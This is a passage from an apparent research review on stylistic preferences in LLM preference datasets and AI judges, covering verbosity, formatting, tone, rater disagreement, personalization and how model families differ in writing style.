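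One math problem asks for the difference between 2(6) + 4(3) and 8(3 + 3). Llama gives each step a heading and explains the order of operations in full sentences, while GPT-4o mostly just writes out the sums. Across the test problems, responses with a formal tone and more mathematical notation tended to win, while those that explained too much tended to lose. For news summaries, the judges seemed to prefer fuller responses, and summaries with an introduction, a conclusion and specific examples tended to win.

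A difference of this kind makes sense, because a reader who can already follow the arithmetic gains little from extra explanation but may need an introduction to follow a news story. However, each task involved only one pair of models. In maths, a solution's position on the style axes nearly always identified the model that wrote it, so the effect of style is almost impossible to separate from anything else the judges liked about GPT-4o's solutions. The researchers also told the judges not to let length influence them, an instruction Arena's voters don't receive.

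### Arena, MultiPref and PRISM

Findeis and colleagues compared three datasets using the same AI annotator and the same 40 traits. They labelled 10,000 pairs from Arena, 10,000 from MultiPref and about 8,000 from PRISM. The table shows the strength of some traits (wins minus losses, as a share of all pairs). The MultiPref figures combine the votes of experts and non-experts.

| Trait | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
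|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| More polite | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| More formal language | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Friendlier tone | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| More casual language | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

A rare trait has a low strength, as humour did on Arena, so the low strength of bold text on PRISM may not mean that participants didn't care about it. Each cell in the next table gives the share of pairs in which the trait applies, then the win rate, calculated from kappa, of the response with more of the trait in those pairs.

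| Trait | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 96% / 58% | 96% / 68% | 94% / 64% |
| More structured formatting | 71% / 62% | 47% / 75% | 20% / 73% |
| More bold and italic text | 60% / 57% | 31% / 77% | 2% / 68% |
| More polite | 42% / 51% | 34% / 71% | 58% / 63% |
| More formal language | 46% / 53% | 37% / 62% | 59% / 65% |
| Friendlier tone | 36% / 53% | 30% / 71% | 41% / 62% |
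| More casual language | 12% / 60% | 7% / 60% | 17% / 35% |
| Ends with a follow-up question | 20% / 43% | 13% / 59% | 28% / 58% |

Bold text differs in only 2% of PRISM's pairs, or about 160 of them. In those pairs, the response with more bold text won 68% of the time, compared with 57% on Arena. PRISM's participants rarely saw bold text, but they seem to have liked it, or something that came with it, when they did. Similarly, structured formatting wins more often in PRISM than on Arena when the responses differ, even though its strength is almost twice as high on Arena.

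Findeis and colleagues attribute the lack of formatting in PRISM to its focus on values. Kirk and colleagues also limited PRISM's responses to 50 words, which is probably another reason, since a response that short has little to format.

In nearly every pair in all three datasets, one response is wordier than the other, so the strength of the preference for verbosity can be compared directly. The wordier response wins most often in MultiPref and least often in Arena. In PRISM it wins 64% of the time, despite the word limit. One more sentence can add a lot of information to a response of about 50 words, so this result doesn't mean that participants would have liked responses several pages long.

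### Why politeness matters less on Arena

Arena's strength for politeness is low even though its pairs differ in politeness more often than MultiPref's do, because the more polite response wins only 51% of the time, compared with 71% in MultiPref.

Careless voting on Arena could explain part of this, but probably not all of it. Random votes pull every trait's win rate towards 50%, and most win rates are lower on Arena than in MultiPref. But random votes would shrink all preferences by about the same proportion, and the preferences shrink by different amounts. The win rate for structured formatting is about half as far above 50% on Arena as in MultiPref, while the win rate for politeness falls almost to 50%.

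The prompts may also matter. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from Chatbot Arena and others from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, where a polite response may be more welcome. The AI annotator could also account for part of the difference, because Gemini and Claude sometimes disagree about politeness.

On Arena, responses labelled more formal win slightly more often than they lose, and so do those labelled more casual. This is possible because the two labels apply to different pairs. The annotator recorded a difference in formality in 46% of pairs but in casualness in only 12%. It may have applied the casual label mainly to conspicuously informal responses, which are more likely when the user has asked for informality.

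A response that ends with a follow-up question wins 43% of the time on Arena but 58% of the time in PRISM. PRISM's participants set out to have a conversation, often about their values, so a question in return may have seemed natural. Many of Arena's visitors come to test two models and may just want an answer.

### Jokes and informal language

Movva and colleagues compared 12 features across datasets, controlling for length, and several of those features are about tone. They left out any feature that appeared in fewer than 5% of a dataset's pairs, which prevents mistakes like the one about bold text in PRISM.

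An informal, expressive tone, with jokes, exclamations or emojis, has a strong positive effect on preferences in Arena. In PRISM, its effect is negative and the largest of the 12 features tested. Flippant jokes in place of real advice raise a response's chance of winning in Arena and Reddit but lower it in HH-RLHF. Reddit's voters also reward informality in general, while HH-RLHF's raters penalize it.

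Findeis and colleagues also found this reversal. The more casual response wins 60% of the time on Arena but 35% in PRISM. The funnier one wins 69% of the time on Arena but about 42% in PRISM, though humour differs in only about 1% of PRISM's pairs. The reversal is more credible because two teams found it with different annotators.

The reversal on Reddit is small. Among the features that Movva and colleagues discovered in the Reddit data itself, slang and colloquial language change the win rate by +7 percentage points, so the more colloquial comment wins between 53% and 54% of the time. Giving a witty joke or one-liner instead of advice changes it by +3 points, so the joke wins about 52% of the time.

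The results can't show whether Reddit's users like jokes more than PRISM's participants do, because the datasets differ in too many other ways. On Reddit, people wrote the jokes, and most of the voters were not the person who had asked for advice. Voters can enjoy a joke in reply to a question about a leaking roof, but the person who asked would probably prefer to know how to fix it. In HH-RLHF, the person who asked was also the rater, and the jokes came from early language models. PRISM's participants often discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke can easily offend, so even someone who upvotes jokes on Reddit might reject one there.

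More broadly, Movva and colleagues found that preferences in Reddit and Arena often conflict with those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. For example, Reddit's voters prefer critical responses that emphasize harms and negative consequences, while Community Alignment's annotators prefer more optimistic ones. One possible reason is that people choose to use Reddit and Arena and vote as they like, whereas researchers recruited the raters for the other three datasets. Recruited raters may take more care to choose the response that seems proper or useful, but none of these comparisons tests this explanation.

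### How sampling determines which preferences appear

Researchers generated the responses in PRISM and Community Alignment differently, so even raters with identical tastes could appear to have different preferences in the two datasets.

If someone in PRISM asks whether to move back in with their elderly parents, one model might decline to give an opinion, another might offer warm encouragement and a third might list the pros and cons. The person's choice among these replies can show what they think of refusals, warmth and lists.

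In Community Alignment, a single model writes all four responses. One might stress duty to family, another independence and a third the cost of care, probably all in a similar tone. The person's choice is then better evidence of their values than of the style they like.

Many of the features that Movva and colleagues found in PRISM concern whether and how the model engages with a controversial subject. Giving substantive information in response to a prompt about abortion raises the win rate by 11 points, and a neutral, formal tone raises it by 9. Asserting definitive opinions lowers it by 8 points, and declining to express a personal opinion lowers it by 14. The participants seem to have wanted the model to discuss the subject without taking a firm side or avoiding the question.

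In Community Alignment, the features are more often about the advice itself. Practical steps and activities have a 17-point advantage over abstract advice about mindset, and optimistic framing has a 12-point advantage. Recommending places off the beaten path has a 7-point disadvantage. Community Alignment's annotators had much less opportunity than PRISM's participants to express a preference about tone, so we can't conclude from these lists alone that PRISM's participants care about tone while Community Alignment's annotators care about content.

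They could express a preference about layout, though, and it was strong. Writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers the win rate by 48 points, to about 26%. A dataset with a fairly uniform style can still contain a strong style preference if one feature varies enough.

Researchers can check how much tone varies between responses before they pay for any votes, because the method from Movva and colleagues finds such differences without using votes. If tone hardly varies, they can first add responses from other models or ask for different tones.

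### Preferences that recur

The preference for structured formatting appears in all three datasets that Findeis and colleagues compared and in all four parts of HelpSteer3-Preference. Longer responses also win in all of these, though the gap is small for multilingual tasks. After controlling for length, Movva and colleagues found consistent preferences across datasets for structured formatting and for direct responses that stay on topic.

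Some less visible features are just as consistent. The response with more examples wins 62% of the time on Arena, about 75% in MultiPref and 70% in PRISM. The response with more confident statements wins 61% to 65% of the time in all three. Of the 40 traits, confidence has the most similar kappa across the datasets. Its consistency is a little worrying because raters often can't check a claim and may treat confidence as a sign that it is true.

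Most of the features whose effects change direction concern manner or willingness to answer. Raters favour responses with casual language, humour or follow-up questions in some datasets and disfavour them in others. This makes sense because structure and examples help with many kinds of question, whereas a suitable tone depends on the subject and on what the user wants from the conversation. Friendliness is an exception, since raters prefer friendlier responses in all three datasets, though only slightly on Arena.

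Whether people prefer refusals also depends on the dataset. A response that refuses wins about 12% of the time on Arena and 34% in PRISM, but 59% in MultiPref, where some prompts come from harmlessness tests.

### Mixing datasets

Developers often train on a mixture of preference datasets, partly to cover more kinds of prompt. If the datasets contain opposite style preferences, the average preference across the mixture may not match any of them.

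Combining datasets can hide opposite style preferences. In the comparison by Findeis and colleagues, responses differ in casualness in about 1,200 Arena pairs, and the more casual one wins about 720 of them (60%). They differ in about 1,360 PRISM pairs, and the more casual one wins about 476 (35%). In the combined data, the more casual response wins about 1,196 of 2,560 pairs, or 47%. A developer who looked only at this figure would conclude that raters hardly care about casual language, although they clearly prefer it in Arena and dislike it in PRISM.

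The result also depends on the proportions of the mixture. With three times as many Arena pairs, the more casual response would win 53% of the pairs. A developer who added more Arena data for its variety of prompts would also change the preferred tone, perhaps without noticing.

A reward model takes the prompt as input along with the responses, so it can learn different style preferences for different prompts instead of averaging them. If casual language wins after playful prompts and loses after questions about religion, the model can learn both patterns, and training on both datasets may work better than training on either alone. Conflicts between datasets are harder to resolve when similar prompts have opposite labels.

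Datasets conflict most clearly over refusals of harmful requests. In HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found that complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers the win rate by 14 points. On Arena, refusing lowers it by 31 points, even though the model was usually right to refuse in the pairs where this feature is strongest. The same harmful request could appear in either setting, and a reward model would have no way to identify from the text which group of raters to follow. Movva and colleagues warn that such conflicts may cancel out or affect the trained model in unexpected ways, because the usual training methods do not represent disagreement between raters. They suggest comparing the preferences in each dataset before training, so that developers can choose which ones the model should learn.

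## How raters differ: experts, individuals and AI judges

Two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each of MultiPref's 10,000 response pairs, so raters can be compared on identical pairs. Findeis and colleagues split the human votes into four sets, two from experts and two from non-experts, with one vote per pair in each set, and measured the strength of their 40 traits in each.

The table shows the strength of the five traits on which the raters differ most. Where a cell has two figures, they come from the two sets of votes.

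| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |

All the raters' preferences point in the same direction, and the differences between them are modest. The wordier response wins about 66% of the time with experts, 69% with non-experts and 70% with GPT-4 Turbo. But the gap of 0.06 in verbosity between experts and non-experts is unlikely to be chance, because two sets from the same group never differ by more than 0.02. For bold text, the two human groups are almost the same, and only GPT-4 Turbo differs noticeably.

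### Do weaker raters use simpler cues?

Findeis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo, and to a lesser extent the non-experts, may follow simpler rules of thumb than the experts. This is plausible, since someone who can't check a proof can still see that it is long and tidy. But at least two other explanations fit the figures.

GPT-4 Turbo is a single rater, while each set of human votes comes from many people. Opposite tastes cancel out when votes are averaged, which could make human preferences look weaker than those of one AI judge.

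The other possible explanation is noise, which would weaken all five traits about equally. The experts' strengths are consistent with this, at 84% to 94% of the non-experts' on every trait. But experts who paid more attention to accuracy would produce much the same pattern.

Agreement within each group could help separate these explanations. If experts judge substance rather than style, two experts should agree at least as often as two non-experts do, even though style predicts their votes less well. If experts' votes are just noisier, two experts should agree less often than two non-experts. A more direct test would be to put a known error in the better-formatted response and count how many raters in each group still choose it.

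Some evidence suggests that experts apply criteria that other raters lack. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which examines how to evaluate long answers to research questions, found that an AI judge agreed more with near-experts than with deep experts. When the two groups reviewed cases where the judge had disagreed with them, they insisted on their own answer about equally often (15–17% of the time), but near-experts deferred to the judge more often, and deep experts more often called the difference subjective. However, the ratings covered qualities such as relevance and citation support, so they don't show that near-experts rely more on style.

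### AI judges compared with people

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues' averages from 2024 gave weak evidence that GPT-4 favors emojis and links more than people do. They also ran a controlled test, in which they removed one feature, such as bold text, from a response and asked GPT-4 Turbo to choose between the two versions. With 200 pairs per feature and ties counted as half a win, the version with emojis or links had a win rate of 87%, and the version with bold text had a win rate of 90%. The test shows that GPT-4 Turbo was sensitive to formatting, but not how far it differed from people, because people did not judge these pairs.

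*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared two people and five AI judges on the same 30 pairs, each with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. The people chose Markdown 57% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, while GPT-4o was close to the human rate at 53%.

The human figure rests on only 60 verdicts from two people, one of whom was Soumik. They agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as they would by chance. With so few verdicts, the true rate at which people choose Markdown could easily be anywhere from 45% to 70%. This is convincing evidence that people differ from a judge that chooses Markdown 97% of the time, but not from one that chooses it 73% of the time.

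The AI judges also differed from each other on length. Soumik had them compare short answers with padded versions of the same answers. Llama and both Gemini models tended to choose the longer version, GPT-4o was neutral and Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter one. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a similar split among its four AI judges. Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer responses, while Skywork, the only trained reward model of the four, hardly did. All four preferred responses with more diverse citations, and more strongly than people did.

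Newer AI judges can also place less weight on presentation than people do. *DSArena* (2026) describes a site where people submit data analysis tasks and vote on reports by two AI agents. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro judged 500 of these comparisons, and each agreed with the human vote about two thirds of the time. People chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for the AI judges. They chose the report with more pages 69% of the time, compared with 58% for the AI judges. People and AI judges differed by less than three percentage points in how often they chose the report with more words or more tables.

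In 37 comparisons, the AI judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in 15 of these cases, and the AI judges in 25 to 29. These results are close to those from the test with a known error, and are the opposite of what the simpler-cues explanation would predict for AI judges. But the comparison favors the AI judges, because their own judgments determined which report counted as more correct. People may also have disagreed with them about which report was more correct, rather than ignored correctness.

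### Agreeing on the differences but not on the winner

Raters can disagree because they notice different things or because they give different weight to the same things. Cao and colleagues found evidence that AI judges differ in the weight they give. They used regression to predict each judge's overall choices from its own comparisons on 87 attributes, which gave a weight for each attribute. A judge's weights were nearly the same when estimated from different halves of the data, but the correlation between two judges' weights averaged only 0.61. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

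The researchers also selected cases where at least 20 attributes could be compared and two judges had given the same answer on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases.

In a small test with seven people and 23 response pairs, two people agreed on 92% of attribute comparisons but only 62% of overall choices. The researchers picked nearly all of these pairs because AI judges disagreed about them, so the 62% is probably lower than it would be for ordinary pairs. Agreement on attributes can also be much lower than 92%. When two AI judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64% of the time.

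### Why people disagree about the same pair

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset with three to five raters per pair. Leaving out cases where everyone was close to neutral, it found that raters preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

They then read a sample of these pairs and noted the likely causes, sometimes more than one per pair. Verbosity was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and format in 20% and 32%. Errors in the responses accounted for only 14% and 24%. In one pair, someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the recipient.

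Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than mistakes. However, they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the raters. Nearly every pair differs in length, so it is easy to attribute a disagreement to verbosity. The evidence for taste would be stronger if it showed the same person repeatedly making the same kind of choice.

### Paragraphs or lists

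Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could look for such patterns. They used a random-slopes model, a regression in which a feature's effect can vary from person to person:

log-odds that A wins = α + β_a z + γx, where β_a ~ Normal(β, τ²)

As in the earlier regression, z is the feature's value and x is the difference in length. The new term, β_a, is the effect of the feature on annotator a. These effects follow a bell curve with mean β and standard deviation τ. If τ is zero, everyone has the same preference, and if it is large, tastes vary widely. The estimate of τ accounts for the limited number of votes, which would make people look different even if their tastes were identical.

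Annotators disagreed most about writing in paragraphs instead of bulleted lists (τ = 0.42). The next highest τ was 0.22, for responding to requests for drafted text with prose instead of an outline or template. On average, annotators strongly preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

These figures imply an average effect of about −0.38, since 18% of a bell curve with that mean and a standard deviation of 0.42 lies above zero. An annotator one standard deviation above the mean has almost no preference between lists and paragraphs. An annotator two standard deviations above it prefers paragraphs slightly more strongly than the average annotator prefers lists.

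Movva and colleagues then tested whether learning this one preference for each person helped predict their votes. They fitted a general model on the less active half of the annotators. For each more active annotator, they started from the general estimate, used between 1 and 16 conversations to adjust the effect of paragraphs, and tested the result on that person's other conversations. Accuracy, measured by AUC, improved by up to 1.1% with 16 conversations. With only a few conversations, choosing those where the responses differed most in this feature worked better than choosing at random.

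The gain is small, but it comes from a single feature that many pairs don't involve, and most annotators already agree with the average. The researchers chose formatting partly because adapting to it carries little risk, whereas adapting to someone's politics could create an echo chamber.

### Opposite tastes behind a small average

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used about 115,000 votes to estimate how tastes vary among Arena's users. Their model allows effects to vary between people and controls for the model that wrote each response and for accuracy as scored by an AI judge. The table gives effects in log-odds. The length effect is for a response one standard deviation longer, and the other effects are for including the feature at all.

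| Feature | Average effect | Standard deviation across users | Users with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% |
| Table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% |
| Link | −0.06 | 1.5 | 48% |

The 48% for links is calculated from the other two figures. Most users prefer longer responses, but users are almost evenly split over emojis and links. The split over emojis could explain why Chen and colleagues found an emoji coefficient close to zero on Arena.

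Fradkin and colleagues inferred the spread from patterns across all the votes, whereas Movva and colleagues followed individual users from vote to vote. The 46% may therefore partly reflect the same person wanting emojis in one conversation but not in another, as well as differences between people.

This also affects their estimate of how much personalization helps. In a simulation, they chose among responses from ten models and compared each choice with Gemini 2.5 Pro's response. Choosing the response that would suit the average user won 54% of the time, and choosing with full knowledge of the user's tastes won 65%. The simulated users have fixed tastes, including tastes for accuracy and for particular kinds of model, so the gain doesn't come only from matching style. If real users' tastes vary between conversations, the gain would be smaller.

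### Personal rankings on Arena

If tastes differ, people may also disagree about which models are best. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. They then measured the rank correlation between each personal ranking and the overall one.

The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which start every model at the same level and adjust the ratings of the two compared models after each vote. It was only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model, where 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. The researchers conclude that a single leaderboard misleads most users.

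The data are too sparse to rank the models reliably for each user. Users submitted 59 different prompts on average, which gives each model only about six comparisons per user. Suppose all users had identical tastes and the models' true strengths had a standard deviation of 0.6 in log-odds. An estimate of a model's strength from six comparisons would have a typical error of about 0.8, so a user's personal ranking would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the true ranking. For a user with 25 votes, the correlation would be about 0.4.

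The gap between 0.43 and 0.04 also points to noise, because both figures come from the same votes by the same people. Gârbacea and colleagues think Bradley-Terry may capture individual preferences better. A more likely reason is that Bradley-Terry gives extreme strengths to models that have had only a few comparisons and won or lost them all, while Elo changes each rating only slightly after each comparison.

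They also predicted personal ratings from the topics and writing style of a user's prompts. The error was 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry than when they predicted the average ratings for everyone. But they tested this on only 18 users and used the same 18 to choose the prediction model's design, so the improvement is probably overstated.

### Preferring a style like one's own

People might like a chatbot more if it writes as they do. Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, using 39 crowdworkers and 314 conversations, half about an emotional experience and half about a factual topic. They told the chatbot to match the user's style, told it to use a different style, or gave it no instructions about style. Afterwards, users rated how much they liked the conversation and how similar the chatbot's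 style was to their own.

The correlation between the two ratings was 0.75 for emotional conversations and 0.67 for factual ones. But when other people read 96 of the conversations and rated the similarity, their ratings correlated at only −0.19 and 0.19 with how much the users had liked them, and neither correlation was statistically significant. The outside raters also agreed poorly with each other, which would weaken any correlation.

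Numaya and colleagues see this as evidence that users and outsiders perceive style differently. In one conversation, the user began formally and the chatbot answered with "Ah" and "huh". The user gradually became more casual but rated the similarity of the two styles only 2 out of 5. The outside raters averaged 4.33, perhaps because the styles had converged by the end.

Users who enjoyed a conversation may also have rated it highly on everything. Their ratings of the chatbot's empathy and engagingness correlated with how much they liked the conversation about as strongly as their ratings of similarity did. A better test would compare how much users liked the chatbot under each of the three style instructions, because those instructions did not depend on whether the user was enjoying the conversation.

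## How models differ in style

The trait labels used to measure what raters prefer can also be used to measure how a model writes. Findeis and colleagues replace the human vote with a label that always picks one target model. Strength then shows whether that model's responses have more of a trait than the responses they are paired with.

The comparison of ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models with GPT-4o used 500 English prompts from Arena. Every model received the same prompts. Otherwise, a model that received more requests for jokes would look funnier than it is.

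GPT-5-Chat's strength for bold and italic text is +0.69. It would get this score if, in 100 pairs, the annotator picked GPT-5-Chat's response 75 times, GPT-4o's 6 times and neither one 19 times.

### Scores depend on the reference model

Every score is relative to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. A strength of zero means that the annotator picked the target model and GPT-4o equally often, so a model with a strength of zero for compliments may still give them.

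The scores depend on which model is the reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores +0.71 on bold text against GPT-4o, so GPT-4o would score −0.71 if Gemini 2.5 Pro were the reference. Claude Opus 4.7 scores +0.34 against GPT-4o but would probably score below zero against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Strength also measures how often a model shows more of a trait, not how much more. If one model always uses one more bold phrase than GPT-4o and another always uses ten more, both score +1. Two models with the same score can therefore look very different, and only a direct comparison between them would reveal this.

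### Ten models compared with GPT-4o

The table shows the strength of six traits, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the annotator.

| Model | Bold and italic text | More verbose | Friendlier | Compliments the user | Ends with a follow-up question | More formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.42 | −0.26 | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.11 | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.06 | −0.14 |
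| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.32 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.05 | 0.06 | −0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.34 | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.23 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.46 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.50 | −0.85 | −0.18 | −0.10 | 0.07 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.43 | −0.58 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.16 | −0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.14 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.65 | 0.38 | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.15 | 0.03 |
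| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.01 |

The biggest change came between GPT-5-Chat and GPT-5.1-Chat. GPT-5-Chat tended to write more than GPT-4o and to use more bold text. GPT-5.1-Chat used less bold text, and its verbosity score of −0.85 means its response was less wordy in at least 85% of pairs. This change went against the preferences of Arena's voters, who in 2024 tended to choose longer and more heavily formatted responses.

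The Gemini models kept their formatting but changed their tone. All three score near +0.7 on bold text, but the compliments score fell from 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to about zero for its successors, and friendliness also fell. Both declines also appear when Claude Haiku 4.5 is the annotator. By contrast, the Claude models went from using less bold text than GPT-4o to using more, while their friendliness changed little.

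Findeis and colleagues observe that the model families have converged in how often they give compliments. The newest model in each family scores within 0.03 of zero, which is about the level of GPT-4o. The Claude models had always been close to that level, so the convergence comes from the successors to GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which give fewer compliments than those two models did.

Large gaps like these are more likely than small ones to appear with a different annotator, but their size may change. In a smaller test with GPT-4o-mini as the annotator, the newest models from the three families ranked in the same order on bold text, but all three scores were less than half as large.

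### How stable each family is

Findeis and colleagues measured stability by taking the largest difference between any two models in a family on each trait, then averaging these differences over all 40 traits. The average was 0.26 for ChatGPT's models and 0.13 each for Claude's and Gemini's. They excluded GPT-4o because it is older than all the other models. The three remaining ChatGPT models were released over a shorter period than the models in either of the other families, so a longer period does not explain their larger differences.

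Most of the instability comes from the release of GPT-5.1-Chat. Averaged over the 40 traits, its published scores differ from GPT-5-Chat's by about 0.25 and from GPT-5.3-Chat's by 0.09.

The average also counts some changes more than once, because a model that starts writing shorter answers usually becomes less verbose, more concise and less formatted. Without verbosity, conciseness, structured formatting and bold text, the averages are about 0.17 for ChatGPT, 0.12 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude. ChatGPT's style is still the least stable, but by a smaller margin.

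Style can change even between revisions of one model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview of an update. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable release's responses and 13.9% of the preview's. Typeset equations appeared in 5.2% and 11.1%, respectively. Meta's two versions of Llama 4 Maverick, covered in the next section, differed much more.

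### Guessing which model wrote a response

A list of traits may miss some of the differences between models. Another approach is to train a classifier to predict which model wrote a response. If it does better than chance, the models' responses must differ in some way, even if nobody can name the difference.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify whether a response came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each model to the same prompts, trained the classifier on 10,000 per model and tested it on the rest. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Models from the same family were harder to tell apart. For four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

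To find out what gave the models away, the researchers altered the responses and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original response | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text masked | 73.1% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% |
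| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Word choice does a lot to distinguish the models, since the classifier remained accurate even when the words were shuffled. With only the first token, it was about 50% accurate. GPT-4o often began with "Certainly", while Claude tended to refer back to the prompt with phrases such as "according to the text".

Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model paraphrased or translated the responses, so exact wording can't be the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' responses also differ in meaning, and that this matters more than the exact words.

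The evidence for this conclusion is incomplete because a paraphrase can keep the length, layout and order of the original. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested this more thoroughly with one model from each of eight families. Their classifier identified the source model for 81.4% of the original responses and 71.9% of full paraphrases, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 55.9% when they also cut words from the beginning and end of each paraphrase and removed its formatting, capital letters and punctuation.

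They also trained a classifier on features such as length, layout, punctuation and repetition, but not the words themselves. It reached 52.4% on the original responses and 48.1% on the paraphrases, so paraphrasing left most of this information intact. Layout and length, as well as meaning, therefore probably survived rewording in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. Still, 55.9% is far above chance, so removing formatting before raters see the responses would leave the models distinguishable.

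### Newer models

The newest models in Findeis and colleagues' comparison are Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.3-Chat and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since, and older style profiles may not describe them. For example, when Sun and colleagues had AI judges describe the styles of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judges said Claude used less formatting. This was still true of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not of the later Claude models in the table.

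Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, measured how well a model family's style carries over to later versions. They took four versions from each of five families and trained the same kind of classifier as Sun and colleagues on the oldest version of each. The classifier identified the correct family for 99.6% of new texts from the oldest versions, but for only 72.0% of texts from later versions. A method they designed to handle such changes reached 84.3% on the later versions, so those versions had kept more of the family style than the first classifier detected.

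Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, compared models from different years by counting features of their writing, which requires no reference model. They took texts that six models had written for a 2024 study, on topics such as climate and health misinformation, and gave the same prompts to six models, most of them newer.

In the texts on health misinformation, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 30,612 contractions (such as "don't") per million words, while GPT-5.4 Mini used 1,236. An earlier Claude Haiku used 2,550. Claude Haiku 4.5 began 46% of its texts with a safety disclaimer, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

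The main difference in how often the models used common words was between older and newer models, not between families. The newer models used more words like "because", "not" and "but", while the older ones used more formal words such as "individuals" and "significant". Mistral Nemo was the only model in the newer group that wrote like the older group, but it came out in mid-2024, early enough to fit the pattern.

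GPT-5.4 Mini used contractions about as rarely as GPT-4o, but GPT-5.3-Chat was clearly less formal than GPT-4o on Arena prompts. These comparisons involve different models and different tasks, so one GPT model's style when answering chat questions is a poor predictor of how another will write an essay.

### Other prompts and instructions

A model's style could also change with the prompt. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of four small open models wrote a response. They trained it on responses to one collection of prompts and tested it on responses to others. Accuracy was at least 88% in every combination, so many of the differences between these models carried over to new prompts.

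The models still wrote differently when given instructions about style. Sun and colleagues told the same four models to answer in a single paragraph of at most 100 words, or in plain text without formatting. A classifier could tell the models apart 93.0% of the time with the first instruction and 91.4% with the second, compared with 96.3% without instructions. The researchers trained new classifiers on these responses, so the results show that the models still differed, but not whether they differed in the same ways as before.

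Ko and colleagues trained the classifier on the original texts and tested it on new kinds of writing, produced with a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's request) that assigned the model a persona. Accuracy fell only to 95.0%, a much smaller drop than for later versions of the models. When the version changed as well, accuracy was 65.3%.

However, a classifier can tell models apart even if only some of their differences remain. A system prompt that asks for a cheerful teacher could make every model friendlier but leave each with its own characteristic phrases. The classifier would be as accurate as before, but the friendliness scores in a style profile would be out of date.

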